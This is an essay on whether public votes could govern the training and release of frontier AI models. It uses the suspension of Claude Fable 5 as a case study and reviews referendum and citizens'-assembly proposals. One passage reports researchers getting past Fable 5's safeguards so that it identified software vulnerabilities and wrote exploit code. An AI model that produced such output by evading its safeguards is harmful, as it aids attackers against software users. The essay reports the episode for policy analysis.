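# Public votes on advanced AI models: whether they could work, and the case against them

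## Who decides today whether an AI model is built and released

In a public vote on an AI model, every eligible person can vote on whether a company may train the model, release it or keep offering it. An AI model is a computer program whose abilities come from training, a process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program handles text, images or code well. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability when it is made. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make frontier models, and they mostly decide for themselves what to build and release.

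This section uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as an example. The company released it in June 2026, the US government forced it off the market three days later, and it was back by July 1.

### The decisions in one model's life

The first decision is whether to train a model, and Anthropic makes it under its own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lets the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals'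 systems already pose similar risks.

Those are the terms of the version in force since July 8, 2026, a month after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic revises the policy often. Its public log lists four versions between February and May 2026, and the July version made five. In a major rewrite that February, the company dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It could make that change without asking anyone outside the company.

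When training starts, nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Citizens could therefore vote then only on a class of models, for instance on whether companies may train models above a certain size.

The next step is internal deployment, a company's own use of a model, which can begin before any release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a document of test results, reports extensive internal use before the launch. Anthropic gave more detail about the predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. Staff began using an early version widely on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. This was Anthropic's first such review. In April, the company released the model only to a small group of partners and noted that its own policy had not required this restriction.

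Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why a company's internal use of its models matters. Employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, and a model inside the company can write code, start training runs and help design its successor, so internal use shapes what the company can release later. Kwon and Casper found that the law covered internal use only partly as of January 2026. California and New York statutes cover it but leave the key word "extensively" undefined, and they require summaries of risk without the test data behind them. The European Union's AI Act seems to cover models that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exemption for pure research. Regulators in all three places have no independent way to find out which models a company is running.

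Citizens could vote on whether companies may use unreleased models to do AI research, and on what checks must come first. A vote on a particular internal model is harder to imagine, since voters may not know it exists.

Evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, take place during both of these stages. Anthropic did most of the evaluations of Fable 5 itself, but it also invited outsiders to test the model, including the independent evaluator METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The company considers their findings when it decides whether to launch.

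One exercise that Anthropic describes shows how much judgment this involves. The company wanted to know whether the model could replace the few world-class specialists a team would need to develop a new biological weapon. As a harmless counterpart, it gave six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, 16 hours to design a defense for crops against an engineered disease. Three of the teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialists. Anthropic nevertheless concluded, on this and other evidence, that the model stayed below its threshold for novel weapons, but called the judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. The conclusion is defensible, because six teams are a small sample and the model did badly on other tasks that call for original ideas, but other people might have reached a different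 one. Voters could hardly settle what such a test shows, though they could be asked how much risk is acceptable or whether someone other than the maker should run the tests.

Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, as a service or as downloadable files. On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two forms. The general public got Fable 5, which came with classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A small group of organizations that defend critical software got Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic decided who got which form, how strict the classifiers would be, and that it would keep business customers' data for 30 days. Citizens could be asked to vote on any of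 these decisions, but a yes-or-no vote on release would leave most of them unsettled.

The federal government had a modest part in this. It had helped test the safeguards before the launch. One week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

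Three days after the launch, the government did intervene, using export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either form of the model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over what it considered a narrow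 flaw, but accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

Most of what is known about the technical side of this dispute comes from Anthropic, which the order hurt, so it calls for some caution, but the sequence of events is not in doubt. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the government's intended role in vetting models before release as "still up in the air". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

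So officials can withdraw a model, at least temporarily and where export controls give them the power to do so. No electorate could have acted within those three days, but citizens could vote beforehand on the conditions under which officials may withdraw a model, or afterwards on whether a suspended model may return.

Fable 5 had changed slightly when it returned on July 1. Anthropic, working with the government, had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company had already changed another safeguard before the suspension, two days after the launch. That safeguard covers requests for help in building competing frontier models. Anthropic later released version 5.1, again in two forms. Such updates are routine, and the company generally decides on them alone. A voter who approved Fable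 5 on June 9 would have approved a model whose safeguards had changed by June 11. Citizens would have to decide which changes need a new decision.

### Forms of public input

Nobody consulted the public at any of these points. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials are deciding AI governance among themselves, recently through a voluntary White House accord and a standards body funded by the companies. Austin cites polls as evidence that most Americans want something else. In one, 57% favored immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction while safeguards are put in place. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These polls measured opinions about policy in general, so they don't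 show what the same people would think about a particular model.

Polls are only one form of public input. These forms differ in how many people take part, from a small sample to the whole electorate, and in how binding the result is.

| Who takes part | The result advises | The result binds |
|---|---|---|
| A sample | Opinion poll, deliberative poll, citizens' assembly | A panel chosen by lot with power to decide, like a trial jury |
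| Anyone who responds | Consultation | Not used in this form |
| Every eligible voter | Advisory vote | Binding referendum, binding initiative |

In an opinion poll, a sample of people answer questions, usually on the spot. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after its members study and discuss the issue, so the organizers can see which opinions change. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Its members produce a joint text, whereas participants in a deliberative poll each fill in a questionnaire.

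Anyone can comment in a consultation. The people who respond are self-selected and may be very different from the population as a whole. The organizer, which may be a ministry or an AI company, is free to ignore their comments.

In a public vote, every eligible person may vote on the question itself rather than for a representative. The vote is a referendum if a government or legislature calls it or the law requires it, and an initiative if citizens or groups put the text on the ballot by collecting signatures. Either kind can be binding, so that the authorities must carry out the result, or advisory, so that they may still do something else. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because a government that has promised to respect an advisory vote will find it hard to back out, and in some places legislators can later amend or repeal what voters have passed.

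Voters can instruct a government to refuse a model a permit only if the model needs one, and the executive order of June 2026 creates no permit requirement. A binding vote on a release in the United States would therefore first have to create the power to stop a model. An advisory vote needs no such power, so it is much easier both to hold and to disregard.

The table also doesn't show how much participants learn before they answer. Members of an assembly may spend several weekends with experts, while a voter may have read one leaflet or nothing.

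### Access and control

People who want ordinary citizens to have more influence over AI often speak of "democratizing" it. The Odyssean Institute, a group that designs methods of citizen deliberation, distinguishes two meanings of the word. Democratizing access means making AI tools readily available for everyone to use and develop, while democratizing governance means giving the public a voice in how AI is designed, deployed and regulated. The institute believes most advocates of democratic AI mean access.

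People can gain access to a model without gaining any control over its release. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, many people got access to a model that few could have used before, but none of them had a say in the launch. If voters rejected a release, they would be exercising control but reducing access. The conflict between access and control is sharpest with open weights, where the numbers that make up a trained model are published so that anyone can download and run it. This form of release spreads access most widely. But once people have copied the files, the company, a government or an electorate can't recall them, and an order like that of June 12 would achieve very little.

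Even people who want more democratic control of AI disagree about the value of a public vote. The Odyssean Institute dismisses much of the existing public participation as symbolic, because the companies that ask for advice still make the decisions. It wants public bodies with real authority. It also quotes the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who considers more participation expensive and misdirected and would rather make the existing administrative and executive process more democratic.

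A public vote could decide whether a model is built or released if voters are asked a question they are able to judge, while the answer can still make a difference, and if somebody is obliged to act on the result. Whether a vote should decide is a separate question. A vote that works as a procedure might still choose worse than executives, officials, legislators or a panel chosen by lot. It might also be right to hold a vote even if it chooses no better than they would, because the people who will live with the model are entitled to decide.

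## Proposals for a direct public say, and the reasons given for them

Since 2023, lawyers, political theorists and campaigners have proposed several ways to give the public a direct say over AI. The main proposals are two national referendums, two worldwide processes based on consultation and random selection, and a ban on superintelligence that would last until the public supports lifting it. They concern AI policy, the pace of development, or the principles AI should follow, and none would put a named model such as Fable 5 on the ballot.

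### Two national referendums

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, first called for a national vote on AI in October 2023. *A National Advisory Referendum on AI?* (Frazier, 2024) proposes that Congress ask all Americans a series of questions about AI policy, which they could answer by mail or online. He recommends questions close to daily life, about people's work, their data and the future of their communities. Voters might also say whether the government's own use of AI needs safeguards, or whether a new regulator would be worth its cost. Frazier describes a single ballot, with no schedule for repeating it. The result would inform Congress but not bind it.

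Frazier argues that Congress may put a nonbinding question on the ballot by ordinary statute. He relies on the Necessary and Proper Clause of the US Constitution, which lets Congress pass laws that help it use the powers it already has. One of those is the power to regulate interstate commerce. AI affects the whole economy, and he reasons that Congress could regulate it better if it knew what the public wanted. Members of Congress have considered similar votes before. They debated one on joining the League of Nations after the First World War, a 1964 resolution proposed an annual national opinion poll, and a 1980 bill by Richard Gephardt would have put three issues to citizens every two years. But the United States has never held a national referendum, so this history shows only that some members thought they had the power. Frazier's argument also covers only advisory votes. A national vote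 that made law by itself would probably require an amendment, because the Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress.

Frazier calls the vote the federal equivalent of a formal poll. One reason to hold a vote rather than rely on ordinary polls is that it would start a campaign in which AI companies and civil society groups explained the technology to voters. The other is political pressure, since the many polls that already existed in 2024 hadn't led Congress to act.

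Later events fit the point about pressure. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from that year in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown anyway. But a government that ignores a large majority in the polls could also ignore one in an advisory vote, though this would probably do it more political harm.

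Frazier also argues that a national vote would keep a single state from setting the rules for everyone, as California arguably did with privacy law, and would make Congress less likely to pass an unpopular law that is hard to undo.

The British proposal is more abstract. Virág Blazsek, a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, submitted evidence to a parliamentary committee studying AI in financial services. Blazsek (2025), in *Written Evidence by Dr Virág Blazsek (AIFS0014) to the UK Parliament*, argues that the most basic philosophical questions about AI are still open, and that Parliament needs answers before it can design a sound framework because different answers lead to different kinds of regulation. Blazsek wants the UK to hold a referendum on these questions, in line with a principle of "democratic authorisation", because the answers could reshape the economy and people's livelihoods.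 In the UK, a referendum binds the government only if the act of Parliament that calls it says so.

A referendum can settle some fundamental questions better than others. Voters can decide how much risk their country should accept in return for faster growth, because that is a choice, but a majority vote can't settle whether a machine understands what it writes.

### A worldwide consultation and an assembly on pace

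*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for choosing citizens by lot to deliberate on AI. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who has helped to design citizens' assemblies, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. Landemore still thinks the best process would be a global citizens' assembly, ideally combined with local referendums, but she doubts there is enough time to organize one before AI becomes much more powerful.

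Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), proposes starting with the fastest method and adding slower ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which each reach roughly a billion people a month through their AI products, would ask their users what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would condense the answers into a draft "constitution", a short statement of principles. The draft could show where regions disagree, for example if people in Western countries put individual privacy first while people in India and much of Africa care more about development and national control of data.

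People from around the world would then discuss the draft online and correct it. Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore considers the United Nations the natural convener. The referendums are the only public votes in the plan.

No court could enforce the finished constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades and which many of its signatories violate daily. States and companies that ignored the constitution would damage their reputations, and Landemore hopes that others would exclude them from joint safety research or from deals on chips and computing power. But the countries and companies that control the chips would have to take part in the exclusion, and they may have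 the most to lose from new limits.

Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first stage. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, and outsiders can't easily see how a model turns millions of answers into one text. Landemore also cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected these texts instead of throwing them out. This comparison is reassuring only if the later stages take place. Otherwise, the companies will have asked the questions and summarized the answers themselves.

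A month or so later, Landemore and Tang turned from the purposes of AI to its speed. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised independent evaluators ongoing access to the company's systems, much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that such promises are not enough. They think companies and governments would rather slow down together than race, but each must be able to trust the others. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Building that trust takes both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators can see whether a company is keeping to the pace, but the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little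 reason to trust their reports.

Landemore and Tang look to a citizens' assembly for that trust. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the AI companies and national governments. It would assure each side about the others without coercing anyone. The assembly would have to revisit the pace as models improve. The plan depends on whether Washington and Beijing would believe people chosen by lot more readily than they believe professional evaluators. Independence would help, but the assembly's members would still rely on technical experts to tell them what is happening inside the companies.

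### A ban until the public agrees

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 gives the public a different role, in which it could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. Superintelligence means AI that would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The one-sentence statement, reproduced in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* (2025), calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is both broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

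Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, calls the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" in the organizers' press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* on superintelligence. This narrower reading covers the condition about science but leaves out the one about the public.

The sentence doesn't define strong buy-in or how to measure it. Polls are the cheapest way, but the five that Hendrix compares are worded differently, and their results differ by 22 percentage points. Transformer also reports that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. Unless some of them change their minds, support can't rise above 70%. A referendum would at least produce an official number, and legislators could set the required majority beforehand.

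Some developers have said they want the public to decide. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 statement, Altman and two other founders of OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Bounds and defaults are general rules about what AI systems may do and how they behave unless a user changes the settings. A company could let the public write these rules and still decide by itself when to launch a model. Another founder, Wojciech Zaremba, asked Tang how far a broader group of people could resolve questions of AI policy, and where such systems fail, according to a transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

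### How close this comes to a vote on a model

| Proposal | Who takes part | What they decide | How often | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier | American voters | Priorities for AI policy | One ballot | Advisory |
| Blazsek | British voters | Fundamental questions of AI | One referendum | Depends on the act that calls it |
| Landemore | AI users, then online participants, then assemblies and some voters | Purposes and limits of AI | Three stages, over months to years | Moral and political |
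| Landemore and Tang | A global citizens' assembly | Pace of frontier AI | Continuing, by the nature of the task | Assurance between rivals |
| Statement on Superintelligence | The public, by unspecified means | Whether a ban may end | Before the ban is lifted | A condition in a proposed ban |

A few other proposals come closer to decisions about particular models, but they rely on small groups rather than the whole electorate. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that OpenAI add a global citizens' assembly to its board, or even replace the board with one, according to an article from Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. A board that controls a company can review a particular launch, so this assembly might end up judging individual models. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an online essay, proposes parallel citizen juries, including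 one for safety review, to oversee artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* describes a council that would write constitutions for models. Federal agencies would buy only models trained to follow one of these constitutions. Developers could refuse to follow one and give up the contracts, but few probably would. The council would therefore affect how models behave without anyone voting on a release.

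One reason to keep citizens from deciding on individual models is that such decisions can depend on diagnosing a technical fault. Citizens could hardly have judged, for example, whether the flaw reported in Fable 5 was serious enough to justify suspending it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that assemblies set limits in advance within which officials can respond quickly to an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Both tasks involve questions about norms, which citizens can judge without technical diagnosis.

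### Consent to a grave risk

Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Spelled out as an argument for a vote, the complaint looks like this:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk without their consent.
2. Frontier AI exposes everyone to a grave risk.
3. People have not consented to it.
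4. A population gives its consent by voting.
5. So companies should not build or release such AI until a majority has voted for it.

Some of the people who build AI accept the second premise. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, on "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. These are personal judgments, and other experts consider them far too high. Still, developers who believe them can hardly say that the risk is too small to ask the public about.

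One possible objection to the third premise is that hundreds of millions of people use AI voluntarily. Tang suggests that until shared rules arrive, people can "vote with our consumption" by using small models for everyday tasks and staying free to switch. But someone who has never used a chatbot would be just as exposed to a catastrophe as a paying customer, who couldn't avoid it by canceling a subscription.

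The fourth premise is the weakest. *Should we build ASI*, a thought experiment on a personal website, supposes that experts know how to build artificial superintelligence and hold a global vote on whether to do so, decided by simple majority. Building it has a 90% chance of producing a utopia, with all diseases cured and everyone richer than the richest person alive today, and a 10% chance of killing everybody. If 51% vote yes, the other 49% face a risk of death that they voted against, so they haven't consented to it the way a patient consents to surgery. Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto, and then nobody could build anything risky. But if the vote is no, people with incurable diseases lose a 90% chance of a cure.

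Defenders of a public vote can make the weaker claim that when individual consent is impossible, each person should at least have an equal say. That is a good reason for a public vote, but legislative elections also give each person an equal, though less direct, vote. The claim matters most when a decision would change the risk sharply, as building superintelligence might, and hardly at all when a new version of a model does the same things a little faster. Because the risk would cross borders, a vote in one country also can't provide the consent of people elsewhere.

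In a related argument, Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* holds that because algorithms turn the public's information into productive capacity, the public must have a say in how that capacity is used. This supports a claim on AI companies, but companies could also meet that claim by paying people or giving them a right to withdraw their data. The argument doesn't depend on risk, so it would apply equally to harmless and dangerous models.

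### Developers as judges in their own case

Under an old legal principle, no one may be the judge in their own case. AI developers decide whether their models are safe enough to release, and they earn money by releasing them. If this principle applies to them, someone else should make that decision.

Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Kornbluh, and hundreds of its employees now hold more than $100 million each. Its share-sale filing warned that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". The warning shows that Anthropic wants to keep that option, though not that it plans to use it, since companies list every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves against lawsuits. The people who would decide whether to use it own shares. OpenAI's founders saw this conflict of interest early and put the business under a board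 whose mission is to serve humanity first. Landemore and Tasioulas presented their citizens' assembly as a better solution.

This argument has the firmest premises of those for public control, but it doesn't show that the public should vote. It shows only that developers shouldn't make the decision themselves. The decision could go to an independent regulator, as it does for new drugs, to a court, or to an auditor whom the companies neither choose nor pay.

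This argument supports giving the decision to the public rather than to officials only if officials are also judges in their own case. Landemore and Tang argue something like this when they write that Washington and Beijing both have powerful incentives not to slow down first. Those incentives are a reason to distrust national governments, but also national electorates. American voters may want their country to win the race as much as their president does, and some of them own shares in AI companies or have jobs that depend on them. The argument therefore favors a body with members from many countries over a national referendum. It does apply to individual models, because the developer faces the same temptation at every launch.

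### Who gave them the authority?

Austin objects to Altman's remark that the world should accept some bad things in exchange for the benefits of AI, because nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, reports that Amodei conceded that "no one" had elected him either, while arguing against letting voters decide AI's future.

Nobody elects the heads of car companies either, and few people think they need a mandate to launch a car. The argument therefore needs two premises about power, that people who make public decisions, which shape a whole society, need authority from its members, and that AI executives make such decisions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) defends the second premise by comparing AI companies to the East India Company, a private business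 that in the 18th century taxed millions of people, ran their courts and had its own armies. According to the essay, AI companies are likewise taking on public functions and colonizing humanity's accumulated knowledge.

The comparison goes too far, since AI companies don't collect taxes or command armies, but they do decide things that governments usually decide, such as how much danger to accept on everyone's behalf. When the British Crown took over from the East India Company, the people of India still had no vote, so moving power from a company to a state doesn't by itself give it to the people affected.

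*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that AI companies are building what everyone wants, a claim executives might use to argue that they need no mandate. A Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans found that they do not consider Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Teslo also quotes Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and thinks people should be angry about it, but who added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." One researcher doesn't speak for an industry, but Teslo's broader point that a small group of like-minded people may misjudge what others want is plausible.

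If executives lack authority, elected legislators have it. Austin asks for representative, transparent and accountable governance, which a legislature and a good regulator could provide. Supporters of a direct vote therefore have to explain why representatives are not enough. Frazier argues that Congress is stuck, with members disagreeing about whether innovation or safety comes first and dozens of bills leading nowhere. Blazsek argues that some questions are too large for ordinary legislation. Landemore argues more broadly that decisions about AI's purpose and limits should not be left solely to elected officials, experts and companies, according to a summary of Landemore (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast hosted by Frazier.

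These reasons support different kinds of votes. Deadlock in Congress is a reason for an advisory vote on policy, at least until Congress starts to pass laws. Blazsek's reason supports a referendum on a lasting question, such as whether to allow superintelligence at all. It does not support a referendum on every new model, because hardly any single release is as important as a change to the constitution.

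### Learning by voting

The last argument is that a vote would educate voters. Frazier expects an official ballot on AI to give companies and civil society groups a reason to explain the technology, and citizens a reason to listen. People would then understand AI better, the result would carry more weight, and later debates would improve. Frazier notes that only a third of Americans had heard a lot about AI at the time. Two years later, introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) still finds that polls can give only broad indicators of public opinion on different proposals.

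Frazier offers no evidence that a vote would have this effect. The companies that would do much of the explaining also have the most money at stake, so voters might hear a lot about AI without understanding it any better. If the effect is real, it is a reason to hold a vote but not necessarily to obey the result, since people can learn from an advisory vote too. A binding vote might teach them more, because more would depend on it. A public vote does have an advantage over citizens' assemblies, which teach only their members, because it gives the whole electorate an occasion to learn.

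How long voters' knowledge stays useful depends on the question they vote on. Companies update their models so often that what voters learned about Fable 5 would soon have been out of date. Knowing how developers test their models, or how much risk other industries may impose on the public, would still be useful at the next vote.

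## Writing the ballot question and keeping up with new models

Before voters can decide on a release, somebody has to draft the text they will approve or reject, usually months ahead. The drafters have to decide which models the text covers, which answers are possible, and how long the result stays valid while the company keeps changing the model.

### One model or a class of models

The simplest ballot question names a specific model, such as "May Anthropic offer Claude Fable 5 to the public?" Voters would know exactly what they were voting on, and test results would already exist. But some people would vote based on whether they like Anthropic, and the result wouldn't apply to later models. An initiative that gave orders to Anthropic alone would also probably not reach the ballot in California, because the state's constitution bars initiatives that assign any power or duty to a private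 company they name or identify.

A question about a class of models lasts longer, but the class needs a definition. Drafters could define it by the amount of computation used in training, which a company knows in advance. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same computation, though, so a fixed threshold would miss more dangerous models over time. Test results measure danger more directly, but they exist only after training and depend on who runs the tests. Users are easy to count, but a threshold based on their number would miss a model such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group.

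In January 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a California measure with a definition of this kind. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026) covers AI applications that are open to the general public and mainly simulate human conversation. The definition describes a kind of product, whichever model runs it, so the rules would have applied to each new version of ChatGPT without another vote. It exempts systems that a business uses only internally. That makes sense in a law about children, but the same exemption in a measure on frontier models would leave out internal deployment altogether.

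### Which answer keeps things as they are

The result of a vote on an AI model may depend on whether the ballot asks voters to permit the model or to ban it. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, observe that voters who are in doubt tend to vote no and keep existing policy. Suppose 40% of voters firmly want a release, 40% firmly oppose it, and 20% are unsure and vote no. Either question then gets only 40% yes, so the release fails if the ballot asks whether to permit the model and goes ahead if it asks whether to ban it.

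The drafters therefore decide whether the company or its opponents must persuade undecided voters. Governments put the burden of persuasion on drug makers and could reasonably do the same with companies that make dangerous AI models, but a decision this large should be made openly rather than through the wording of a question.

A neutral body can help word the question. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union, the government planned a yes-or-no question on whether the country should remain a member. The Electoral Commission tested the question on voters and recommended naming both options, "remain" and "leave", and the government agreed. A ballot on a model could likewise name "release" and "do not release".

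A plain vote on release would leave the details to the company. Drafters can attach conditions, such as testing by outsiders before release, but each one makes the text longer. Klaus and colleagues report that Californians already complain that initiatives are too complicated and that they lack the information to choose well. The OpenAI and Common Sense text is 13 pages long, and few voters would have read it to the end.

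### When an update becomes a new model

The drafters of a ballot question about Fable 5 would have needed a rule for which updates an approval covers, because the model changed within two days of its launch. This is less of a problem for data centers, the subject of several local votes in 2026, because the building is much the same a year after the vote.

A rule that identifies a model by its name is easy to apply but also easy to evade, because the company could put a much stronger model behind an old name. A rule based on the model's internal numbers would catch this, but it would also treat minor retraining as a new model. If changes to safeguards counted as well, Anthropic would have needed two more approvals within about three weeks, and the repair that brought Fable 5 back would have had to wait for a vote. The drafters could exempt changes that only strengthen safeguards, but even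 that repair had a downside for harmless requests.

A better rule would require a new decision when a model can do something dangerous that the approved version could not. Somebody would then have to test every update and judge the borderline cases. One California initiative, which failed to qualify in August 2026, would have applied a similar rule to companies that grew out of nonprofits. According to the California Secretary of State's summary (2026), these companies would have needed a state board's approval before "materially expanding technological capabilities" of advanced AI. In practice, the board would have decided what "materially" meant.

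### The rival chatbot measures in California

California let OpenAI write a ballot question about its own product. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill, backed by Common Sense Media, on children's use of chatbots. On October 22 the group filed an initiative with similar provisions. It would have kept children from using certain "companion chatbots", which simulate human relationships, and allowed damages in lawsuits over harm to children. It would also have banned smartphones during the school day. A voter who wanted the chatbot rules but not the phone ban would have had to accept or reject both.

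OpenAI filed a rival initiative on December 5. It mostly repeated a law that Newsom had already signed, CalMatters reported, and under both measures, the one with more yes votes would win. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the existing law, accused the company in a statement of trying to "freeze future efforts" at regulation.

A rule that the measure with more votes wins can defeat a proposal that most voters prefer. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 55 want strict rules but prefer mild ones to none, 20 want only the mild rules, and 25 want neither. If they all vote yes on everything they can accept, the strict measure gets 55 votes and the mild one 75. Both have a majority, but only the mild measure takes effect, even though 55 voters prefer the strict one. Those voters could prevent this by voting no on the mild measure, but if they have overestimated their numbers, they may end up with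 neither. Since OpenAI's measure largely matched existing law, it could have blocked Common Sense's proposal while changing very little.

Switzerland avoids this problem when its parliament puts a counterproposal on the same ballot as a citizens' initiative. Voters can approve both and then answer a separate question about which one they prefer if both pass. In the example, the strict measure would win.

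Californians never faced the choice, because the two sponsors announced on January 9, 2026, that they had merged their measures. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense, said in the announcement (Common Sense Media, 2026) that they did not want to "confuse voters with competing measures". The merged text required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and submit to independent safety audits. It dropped the smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports that it also dropped families' right to sue, which was in Common Sense's original measure. Other children's groups had no part in the merger talks. If the merged measure had reached the ballot, voters could have approved or rejected it but could not have restored the provisions the sponsors had given up.

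In February, eight advocacy groups criticized the details in a letter to legislators (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the text defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which leaves out mental distress. They overstated this a little, since other clauses covered eating disorders and emotional dependence, but the duties to assess and reduce risks did depend on that definition. They also noted that only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, with penalties of at most $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct.

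Someone asked to sign the petition would hardly have noticed any of this. The petition's summary came from the California Attorney General, not the sponsors. That summary, *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), mentions neither the definition of severe harm nor the size of the penalties. It also omits the clause that became the most controversial, which let the legislature amend the measure only by a two-thirds vote in each house, and only in ways that served its purposes. John Bennett, one of the letter's signers, considered these limits dangerous for a technology that changes so quickly. "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two," he said, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

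The two-thirds clause was looser than California's default. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* explains that the legislature can't change a voter-approved initiative without another public vote unless the initiative allows it. But the sponsors could have allowed changes by simple majority, and an ordinary law on the same subject would have been easier to change than an initiative with either rule. The clause also limited amendments to the measure's purposes. The measure's opening section mentions innovation and economic progress, so a company might have argued in court that a stricter amendment went against them.

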